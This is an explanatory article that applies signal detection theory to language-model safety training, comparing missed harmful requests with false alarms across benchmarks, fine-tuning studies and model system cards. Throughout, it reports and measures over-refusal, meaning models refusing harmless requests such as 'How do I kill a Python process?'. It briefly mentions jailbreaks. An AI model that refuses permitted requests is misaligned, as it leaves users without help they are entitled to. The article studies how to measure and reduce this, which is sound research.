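# How safety training trades missed problems against false alarms in language models

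## Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A language model is a program that produces text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Much of what developers want from an assistant involves telling cases apart. For example, it should refuse to help with a poisoning but still explain which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and it should point out bugs in code without objecting to correct code. Developers work towards this with safety training, which follows pretraining (learning from a large body of text) and aims to make the model avoid harmful, dishonest or otherwise unwanted behaviour.

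When a model sorts problems from non-problems, it can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, which is an objection to something harmless or correct. A household smoke detector can likewise stay silent while a mattress smoulders or go off over burnt toast. Turning up its sensitivity reduces missed fires but causes more false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the device to explain why the body produces so much needless pain, cough and anxiety, since a false alarm does little harm while a miss can kill. But frequent false alarms make people less responsive to real ones, as *An Online Anomaly Detection Approach for Fault Detection on Fire Alarm Systems* points out, so people may stay in bed during a fire even if their detector never misses one.

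The same pair of errors turns up in four tasks that language models perform.

| Task | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | The model answers a harmful request | The model refuses a harmless request (over-refusal) |
| Flagging content | The model lets a harmful post through | The model flags a harmless post |
| Reviewing code | The model overlooks a real bug | The model reports a bug in sound code |
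| Responding to a user's correction | The model gives in to a user who is wrong | The model rejects a correction that is right |

In the last row, the problem to detect is a mistake by the user. A model can avoid every false alarm by always giving in to the user, or avoid every miss by never giving in.

If a newly trained model answers fewer harmful requests than the old one, it may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. Counting the harmful requests it answers doesn't show which. In the early 1950s, psychologists and statisticians worked out a way to distinguish these two kinds of change.

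### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among the theory's applications. The theory assumes that each item gives the decider some amount of evidence, which one can picture as a position on a line. For a model deciding whether to refuse a request, the position represents how harmful the request looks. Harmful requests lie further to the right on average, but a carefully worded request for a weapon recipe can look innocent, and a novelist's question about a murder can look harmful. The harmful and harmless requests therefore form two overlapping bell-shaped distributions along the line.

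The decider needs a threshold, the amount of evidence at which it starts to object. The detection rate, H, is the share of the harmful distribution beyond the threshold, called the hit rate or recall in other fields. The miss rate is one minus H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the harmless distribution beyond the threshold.

Stanislaw and Todorov give an example in which both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 2. A threshold at 0.5 yields a detection rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the false-alarm rate to about 16%, but also lowers the detection rate to about 84%. At 2, the false-alarm rate is about 2%, but the decider misses half of the real problems. Moving the threshold never improves both rates at once. Improving both requires less overlap between the distributions, which the decider can achieve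 with better evidence or by making better use of it.

Researchers can't read a language model's threshold directly, so they infer it from behaviour, as psychologists do with people. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did this using refusals from 13 models. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They caution that the result describes how well a model's refusals line up with harm, not whether the model can recognise harm. A model might recognise a dangerous request and answer it anyway, which would make it look poor at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

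### Two measures and a curve

Two formulas turn the pair of rates into separate measures of ability and readiness to object:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% has a z of 0, 95% has 1.645, and 1% has −2.326.

The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, or how well the decider tells problems from non-problems, regardless of where its threshold is. A d′ of 0 means the decider cannot tell them apart. The second measure, c (for "criterion"), is the threshold's position relative to the neutral point where the two curves cross. It is 0 at that point, positive for a decider that is slow to object and negative for one that objects readily. Some authors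 leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, z(H) is 1.5 and z(F) is −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses two imaginary people in a memory test to show why one needs both measures. They look at faces, half of which they have studied, and say which ones they have seen before. The first person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. Their memories are equally good, with a d′ of about 2.0 for both, but the second person says "yes" more readily, with a c of about −1 compared with 0 for the first. Most people would conclude that the first has the better memory, because the first gets 84% of the answers right and the second gets 74%.

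The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the decider never objects, to the top right corner, where it always does. Each value of d′ has its own curve. For d′ = 0 the curve is the straight diagonal, and higher values bend it towards the top left corner, where the decider would catch every problem and raise no false alarms. A system's operating point is its current position on the curve.

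A change in training can therefore move a model's operating point along its current curve, which trades one error for the other, or lift the model to a higher curve, which makes it possible to reduce both. It may also do some of each. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan draw much the same distinction for diagnosis in medicine and industry, between methods that raise accuracy and methods that keep the number of false alarms reasonable for the number of true cases found.

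Gupta and Tanwisuth shifted models' threshold for refusing with almost no change in sensitivity, though they did this through instructions rather than training. They changed the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places ahead of the user's message, from vague wording to explicit wording with a rule for uncertain cases. The average threshold, c, fell from 0.506 to 0.363, so the models refused more readily. Average sensitivity, d′, went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

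Hu (2026) reports results for two related models on *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark in which models decide whether to flag content as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, missed 7.7% of the harmful items and flagged 84.8% of the harmless ones. A version trained further on the outputs of a reasoning model missed 20.8% of the harmful items and flagged only 16.5% of the harmless ones. The second model was much better at telling the two apart, with a d′ of roughly 1.8 compared with 0.4 for the first. It missed more harmful items because its threshold for flagging was also higher, so the miss rate alone would make the extra training look damaging. The second model also reasoned before it decided, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

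Both measures rest on assumptions. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the threshold only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and researchers can't check this from a single pair of rates. If the assumption fails, d′ changes as the threshold moves, so a change in threshold alone can look like a small improvement in telling problems from non-problems. Researchers who can observe a system at many thresholds often prefer the area under the ROC curve, which equals the share of cases in which the decider would pick out the real problem if it saw one problem and one non-problem side by side. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another difficulty is that z is infinite at 0% and 100%, and a model that refuses every harmful item on a short test will have a rate of 100%. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, changes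 only these extreme rates. With n items of the kind in question, a rate of 0 becomes 0.5/n and a rate of 1 becomes (n − 0.5)/n, so 20 refusals out of 20 count as 97.5%.

### A million requests

When real problems are rare, a system with low error rates can still raise more false alarms than it catches problems. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all items that are real problems, is then 0.1%. If the assistant refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, its d′ is 1.645 + 2.326, or about 3.97, nearly double that of the people in Wixted's memory test. It correctly refuses 950 harmful requests, but it also wrongly refuses 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

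Now the developer lowers the threshold to catch more harmful requests, without improving anything else. Detecting 99% of them requires z(H) to rise to 2.326. Because d′ stays at 3.97, z(F) must rise to 2.326 − 3.97, or about −1.645, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests stopped | Precision |
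|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 1% | 3.97 | 0.34 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Lower threshold | 99% | 5% | 3.97 | −0.34 | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Better discrimination | 99% | 1% | 4.65 | 0 | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |

The lower threshold catches 40 more harmful requests but raises 39,960 more false alarms, or 999 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more damage than 999 wrongful refusals. The same change looks much better when described as rates, with the miss rate falling from 5% to 1% and the false-alarm rate rising from 1% to 5%.

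The last column gives precision, the share of the system's objections that are right. It depends on the base rate, b, as well as on the two rates:

precision = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

With 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, even a small F produces more objections to harmless requests than there are harmful requests. The original system is right in 950 of its 10,940 objections, or about 8.7%. After the threshold drops, it is right in 990 of 50,940, or about 1.9%.

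When problems are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, even if the detector is good. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which people looked for faulty products with the help of alarm systems. The better of the two systems had a d′ of 2.6 and a neutral threshold. Half of the products were faulty, and 90% of its alarms were right. In a factory where one product in a thousand is faulty, fewer than 1% of the same system's alarms would be right.

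The third row of the table shows a model on a higher curve, with a d′ of 4.65. It catches 990 harmful requests, as many as the system with the lower threshold, and stops no more harmless ones than the original. Its developer could instead keep the detection rate at 95%, which would cut false alarms to about 1,300 and raise precision to about 42%. When problems are rare, most of the gain in precision has to come from fewer false alarms, because so few problems are left to catch.

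These counts depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where real evidence is least likely to follow a normal distribution. Raising detection from 95% to 99% in a real system might add many more or many fewer than 40,000 false alarms.

### Safety training and one-sided tests

Safety training usually begins with examples of desired responses, such as a polite refusal to provide a bomb recipe, which the model learns to reproduce. Developers then collect judgements from people or other models about which of two responses is better. They use this preference data in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

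If every request in such training is harmful, refusing is always the better response, so a model can earn the same top ratings by learning to recognise harm or by learning to refuse everything. A test made only of harmful requests has the same defect. In the million-request example, the original system would score 95% on such a test, the one with the lower threshold 99%, and a system that refuses every request 100%. Wixted illustrates this with a memory test containing only faces the person has studied, on which somebody with total amnesia who always says "yes" gets a perfect score.

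Hu's results show how badly a test of harmful items alone could mislead a developer choosing between models. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 7.5% of the harmful items and Llama-3.1-8B missed 7.7%, so they would score about the same on such a test. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items, while Llama flagged 85%. Hu put roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items into the benchmark to reveal such differences.

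A balanced test, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, would give the first two systems in the million-request example the same overall score of 97% correct, although the first misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, while the second misses 1% and wrongly stops 5%. Precision on that test would be about 99% for the first and 95% for the second, which would not show how rarely either system would be right when it stopped a request in real traffic. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids these problems, because readers can then calculate d′ and c, as well as precision for whatever base rate they expect.

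The harmless items also have to be hard enough to provoke some false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe this problem in research on attention, where people watch for rare events and detect fewer of them over time. False alarms should rise if the watchers are losing the ability to tell events from non-events, and fall if they are only becoming more reluctant to respond. But many of these experiments had almost no false alarms to begin with, so there was no room for a fall and researchers could not tell the two explanations apart. A refusal test whose harmless half asks for banana bread recipes would have the same problem. Hardly any model refuses those requests at any threshold, so a model could become much more prone to refusing without its test results changing.

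## Why training models to refuse harmful requests makes them refuse harmless ones

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues taught language models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them (training them further) on ordinary instructions with helpful answers, plus a small number of harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when about 5% of the examples are refusals, a model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful requests, usually with no loss of general ability. But Bianchi and colleagues found that their tuned models refused some harmless requests.

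*XSTest* (2023), a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, measures this side effect with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. One version of Llama 2 replied that a question about how to blow up a balloon was "not meaningful". Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were overfitting to vocabulary, giving too much weight to words like "kill" and too little to the rest of the sentence.

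A year later, Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, *OR-Bench* (2024). It has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, including a hard subset of 1,319 that even strong models tend to refuse. It also has a set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. We would expect this pattern if the models were about equally good at recognising harm and differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing.

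### Both error rates in 2026

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) found a less clear pattern in an audit of 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The audit used XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets of prompts about social groups. One of these, ToxiGen, is mostly about hate speech, and the other, BOLD, contains harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Another language model sorted more than seven million responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Only an unsafe answer to a toxic prompt counted as a miss, so a model could avoid a miss without refusing, for instance by correcting a hateful premise.

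The table shows the results of four models on OR-Bench. The values of d′ and c in the table and the rest of the section were calculated from the published error rates and do not appear in the papers.

| Model | Toxic prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% | 5.36 | −0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% | 3.97 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% | 3.33 | 1.13 |
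| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% | 1.43 | −0.48 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B differ mostly in their thresholds for refusing, with Llama refusing readily and DeepSeek hardly ever. Qwen-2.5-7B refuses fewer harmless prompts than Llama and also gives fewer unsafe answers to toxic ones. Airavata, a model developed for India, refuses four in ten harmless prompts and still gives an unsafe answer to more than a tenth of the toxic ones.

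Across all the models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.03), and they conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting its vulnerability to harmful prompts. This result depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation in their published OR-Bench results is about −0.38, so models with more false alarms tended to have fewer misses. With so few models, chance could produce a correlation of that size.

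Even a zero correlation between false alarms and misses across models would be compatible with a trade-off within each model. A lower threshold for refusing gives a model more false alarms and fewer misses, while a poorer ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones gives it more of both. These effects can cancel out across models, so testing for a trade-off requires comparing the same model before and after a change in its training.

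The audit's false-alarm rates are also more reliable than its miss rates. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second model grade the responses, and the two graders' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, while their rates of unsafe answers correlated at only 0.36. On ToxiGen, one grader put Llama-3.1-8B's miss rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, because their grades differed on responses that gave partial help or added disclaimers to it.

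On XSTest, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.8% of the safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%, far below the 38% that Röttger and colleagues reported for Llama 2. Some of that drop comes from testing conditions, since Llama-2-7B refused only 9.8% in the audit. The remaining false alarms often involved particular words. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, nearly twice its average for all harmless prompts in the set, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata made the opposite error, giving unsafe answers to 9% of the hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the audit. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training data contain many hateful examples about prominent groups and few about disabled people. They could not check this from the models' behaviour, but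 three other papers from 2026 examine how harmful examples in training could lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

### How refusals spread

Fine-tuning slightly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of examples. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes it refuse one prompt also alters its responses to others. Lu and colleagues describe the size of this effect with a similarity term, K.

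Suppose the model trains on a toxic prompt x with the refusal y. For some other prompt x′, the change in the log-probability of that refusal is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here π is the model's probability of giving a response and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. G describes how the training error on x changes with the model's raw scores for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The minus sign makes the model move so as to reduce that error, which in this case means towards refusing. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. K determines how much of the adjustment reaches x′:

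K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)ᵀ

Here z is the model's raw scores, and ∇z(x) is how much each score for prompt x would change if each parameter changed slightly. K compares the prompts x and x′ by multiplying ∇z(x) and ∇z(x′). K is large when the same parameters affect both prompts' scores in the same way, so a refusal learned on x carries over to x′. If the scores depend on different parameters, K is close to zero and training on x barely changes the scores for x′.

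K is a large table of numbers, so Lu and colleagues measure its overall size and divide that by the size they get when x′ is compared with itself. They calculate this ratio only for the first token of the response, because earlier research found that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses.

They then measured K during safety training, using 25 toxic prompts and 25 harmless look-alikes from XSTest, plus 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between the toxic prompts and the look-alikes at the start and stayed high. Training taught the model to refuse without teaching it to treat the two groups differently, so the probability of refusing rose for both a question about terminating people one dislikes and a question about eliminating jobs at a company. The probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of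 training.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a training prompt lead models to refuse harmless requests. One example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but the training pairs the whole request with a refusal, including harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

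To collect these triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They kept a trigger only if GPT-4o answered it, and then produced three rewrites of each, increasingly different from the original.

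They tested these prompts on a version of Llama 3 whose refusals another developer had largely removed. Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of the triggers and 2.0% of the loosest rewrites. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused 100% and 96.4%. When helpful answers to harmless prompts carried 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71.4% and 45.4%. This last gap between the triggers and the loosest rewrites fits Lu and colleagues' account, in which spillover weakens as prompts become less alike. But the model trained on harmful prompts alone also learned to refuse almost anything, including 96% of the loosest rewrites, which suggests that similarity to the harmful prompts isn't the whole explanation.

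The wording of the refusals also matters. In a typical safety dataset, a refusal opens with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data, changing only the target responses to the harmful requests. The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training.

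| Response to harmful requests in training | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% |

Reasons of the last kind name the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior". To write a specific reason, the model has to take account of what the user wants to do. A stock refusal is the same for every harmful prompt, so the model can learn to give it in response to any surface feature that these prompts share.

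Kim and Kim tested whether the meaning of the stock refusal sentence made the model refuse safe prompts. They replaced that sentence with "Thank you for asking!" in every safety response and kept the reasons that followed. The model then answered only 44% of the safe prompts, compared with 71% when the responses gave only reasons. With 15 different wordings of the refusal instead of one, it answered 55%. Repeating the same opening therefore seems to cause much of the problem. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' analysis, in which the first token was important, because a fixed opening teaches the model the same first token for every harmful prompt.

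In another experiment, Kim and Kim used the stock refusal only in responses to prompts containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. That rate stayed at 88% or higher when the stock refusal was attached to other words. The results for the other words were less clear. The share of harmless "kill" questions answered fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three prompts out of 50. The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the stock refusal was attached to any of the other words.

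### Remedies and their cost in misses

One remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers. But if a harmless prompt and a toxic one depend on the same parameters, training the model to answer the harmless prompt also makes it more likely to answer the toxic one.

Lu and colleagues therefore try to reduce K before safety training. They take 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts, and use contrastive learning to move the model's internal representations of the two groups apart while drawing those within each group closer together. They apply this at a middle layer and hold the later layers fixed. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that moving the groups apart lowers an upper limit on K, and they measured a substantial drop in K between the groups. They then safety-train the model using Bianchi and colleagues'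 method, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals.

The next table compares models with and without the contrastive stage. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench because the training included XSTest's safe prompts. The detection rate is the share of 938 toxic prompts that received a safe response.

| Model | Training | Toxic prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
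| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety training only | 72% | 28% | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive stage first | 81% | 17% | 1.83 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety training only | 95% | 66% | 1.23 | −1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage first | 94% | 29% | 2.11 | −0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety training only | 93% | 41% | 1.70 | −0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive stage first | 91% | 15% | 2.38 | −0.15 |

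The contrastive stage improved discrimination in all three models, raising d′ by 0.66 to 0.88. The two larger models also developed a higher threshold for objecting, which explains why their misses increased slightly, from 5% to 6% and from 7% to 9%. The smallest model had fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues added the same XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, to ordinary safety training. This cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 66% to 47% without more misses, but it didn't reduce Llama-3-8B's refusals, and that model's misses rose by two points. The contrastive stage weakened general knowledge, lowering Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 45% to 39%.

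Researchers usually try to reduce these refusals by adding harmless examples to the training data. Most use general instructions, which have little in common with the harmful prompts, so the model never learns that it should answer the harmless parts of those prompts. Xue and colleagues replaced some 22,000 general examples with 248 built from the refusal triggers.

Both error rates were measured before and after safety training, so we can see what the training itself changed. The table uses JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same format. Where the model refused all 100 harmful requests, the calculation uses a refusal rate of 99.5% instead of 100%, following the correction for extreme rates that Stanislaw and Todorov describe.

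| Llama 3 with refusals removed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned with general examples | 100% | 96% | 0.83 | −2.16 |
| Fine-tuned with trigger-based examples | 97% | 56% | 1.73 | −1.02 |
| Reinforcement learning with general examples | 100% | 67% | 2.14 | −1.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with trigger-based examples | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |

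Fine-tuning with general examples moved the threshold by more than three standard deviations. d′ rose slightly, but with 100 prompts of each kind, that could easily be chance. The main change was that the model refused more often. It refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems, none of which it had refused before. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so the experiment shows the effect in an extreme form.

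Training on trigger-based examples clearly improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. So did reinforcement learning with an automatic rule that rewarded the model according to whether its response was harmful. Safety training can therefore teach a model to recognise harm better, at least when the examples or rewards require it to tell similar requests apart.

However, the trigger-based examples increased misses. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, the fine-tuned model answered 8.0% with trigger-based examples and 1.4% with general ones. With reinforcement learning, it answered 25.3% and 8.2%. This increase is a serious drawback if the requests are dangerous, even though discrimination improved, and a developer could give up some of the reduction in false alarms to get fewer misses. Xue and colleagues also state that their method brings refusals of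 harmless prompts below the level before safety training, but their fine-tuning results don't support this. On Koala, a collection of ordinary user queries, the model refused 5% before safety training and 21% after it, even with trigger-based examples.

Kim and Kim propose deleting the stock refusal and training on reasons alone. This left Llama-3.1-8B's miss rate at 2% on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, but raised it from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, a similar set. Combining the AdvBench results with those for the safe prompts in XSTest gives a rise in d′ from 1.77 to 2.61 and in c from −1.17 to −0.75, so the model became better at telling harmful requests from safe ones and less inclined to refuse. For Mistral-7B, the same calculation gives a small rise in d′, from 2.30 to 2.43, and a larger one in c, from −1.18 to −0.54. Its false alarms fell from 51% to 25%, mostly because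 its threshold for refusing rose, and its misses increased from 1% to 4% on AdvBench and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct.

The results for Mistral look better on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's training. Across four sets that include jailbreaks, Mistral answered 15% of the requests after training on reasons alone and 16% with the stock refusal included. With misses essentially unchanged and false alarms cut in half, discrimination must have improved. The two calculations disagree partly because models refuse nearly everything on the openly harmful sets, and Kim and Kim round their rates to whole percentages. A true rate between 0.5% and 1.5% appears as 1%, which is enough to shift d′ by 0.4. Kim and Kim do not give rates from before safety training, so their results compare kinds of refusal but do not show the overall effect of safety training on the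 models.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and earlier Claude models

The models in these experiments are small, and the researchers trained them on a few hundred or a few thousand refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives both error rates for several commercial models. Anthropic released Sonnet 5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, in June 2026.

One of its tests covers cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs programs. The test has 61 malicious prompts, such as requests to write malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted prompts, such as requests to check a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, without the separate safeguards that may block requests once a model is in use.

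| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests carried out | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% | 2.66 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 2.81 | −0.03 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% | 3.01 | −0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% | 3.30 | −0.02 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, misses fell from 23.4% to 7.6%, while false alarms rose from 2.7% to 8.5%, if every permitted request the model did not carry out counts as a refusal. Almost all of this change comes from a lower threshold for refusing. The rise of 0.15 in d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, is too small to mean much with only 61 different prompts of each kind, because ten runs of the same prompt give less information than ten different prompts.

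Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how common malicious requests are. Suppose one in every hundred cybersecurity requests is malicious. Out of 10,000 requests, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 16 more of the 100 malicious ones than Sonnet 4.6 would, and about 570 more of the 9,900 permitted ones. That is about 36 more permitted requests refused for each additional malicious one. The true ratio is probably lower, since most permitted requests are less sensitive than those in Anthropic's test. But some malicious requests could do great damage, and stopping one of them may justify refusing 36 permitted requests.

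A model can improve on both counts. Mythos 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 did and carried out more of the permitted ones, with a d′ of nearly 4. But Mythos 5 is also far more capable, and it outperforms both Sonnet models by a wide margin on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of its better discrimination comes from safety training and how much from a better understanding of what the requests involve. Greater capability also doesn't seem to determine the threshold for refusing. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same class, wrongly refused more permitted requests than Sonnet 5 did.

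### Whether easy tests hide the trade-off

Anthropic also runs a much broader test of single requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The models had the following rates on the claude.ai website, which adds a system prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.29% | 0.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 1.54% |
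| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.79% | 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.51% | 0.49% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 4.6, although Fable 5's advantage on harmful requests is about as large as the margin of error. Sonnet 5 missed fewer harmful requests but raised more false alarms, as it did in Claude Code. The increase in false alarms was only about half a percentage point, compared with nearly six points on the cybersecurity test.

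Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both harmful and harmless requests. It handled 96.65% of the harmful requests safely, down from 97.71%, and refused 0.59% of the harmless ones, up from 0.40%. Anthropic traces the two changes mainly to different subjects. The extra misses were mostly answers about illegal drugs, where advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. The extra refusals were concentrated on questions about explosives, including some about safety procedures and regulation. The model had become more permissive about drugs and stricter about explosives, which in the totals looks like a general decline in its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

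The easiest of these tests shows no trade-off. It consists of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts about elections, and both Sonnet models refused every harmful prompt and none of the harmless ones. The two models' thresholds differ considerably on cybersecurity requests, but a developer couldn't tell that from the election results alone. Anthropic describes the models' behaviour on election requests with ambiguous context, where errors are more likely, but gives no error rates.

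Mythos 5 also outperformed Sonnet 4.6 on the hardest of these tests, so easy tests don't explain the cases in which both error rates fall.

Harder questions can also expose excessive caution in a model that doesn't openly refuse. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering asks about people in short passages, only some of which contain the answer. When the answer was missing, Sonnet 5 correctly chose "cannot be determined" 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Sonnet 4.6. When the passage contained the answer, Sonnet 5 was right only 72.4% of the time, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because it still chose "cannot be determined". Yet on a test that asks for opposing political views, Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of prompts, less than either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

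## Tests of whether a model became stricter or more accurate

To find out what makes a model stricter or more accurate, researchers can change one thing about it and keep the test items fixed. They have mostly changed the instructions, which are easy to change, and less often the training. As before, the d′ and c values in the tables are calculated from the published rates.

### Changing the instructions

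Gupta and Tanwisuth found that clearer system prompts moved the threshold but barely changed discrimination. They also varied what the prompts asked for, using eight types. For example, an "answer" prompt tells the model to help directly where it can, a "refuse" prompt tells it to put preventing harm first, a "clarify" prompt tells it to ask when a request is unclear, and an "evidence" prompt tells it to answer only what the evidence supports. They wrote each type at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. They tested ten open-weight models with every prompt on the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

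On average, c was highest under answer prompts, at 0.553, and lowest under refuse prompts, at 0.302. At those values, a model with a d′ of 2.4 would miss 26% of unsafe requests and refuse 4.0% of safe ones under answer prompts, compared with 18% and 6.7% under refuse prompts. All 13 models had a lower c under refuse prompts than under answer prompts. Discrimination also varied, with an average d′ of 2.46 under answer prompts and 2.25 under evidence prompts, but which prompts gave the higher d′ differed from model to model.

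Gupta and Tanwisuth summarise these effects with partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. Prompt type had a partial η² of .286 for c and .080 for d′. These figures exaggerate the contrast, since prompt type moved c by 0.25 standard deviations and d′ by at least 0.21. The formula for c halves the sum of the two z values, so random error in the rates affects d′ twice as much, and a shift of the same size explains less of the variation in d′. The agreement among all 13 models and the result for clarity, where c moved by 0.14 and d′ by no more than 0.06, are better evidence that prompts act on the threshold.

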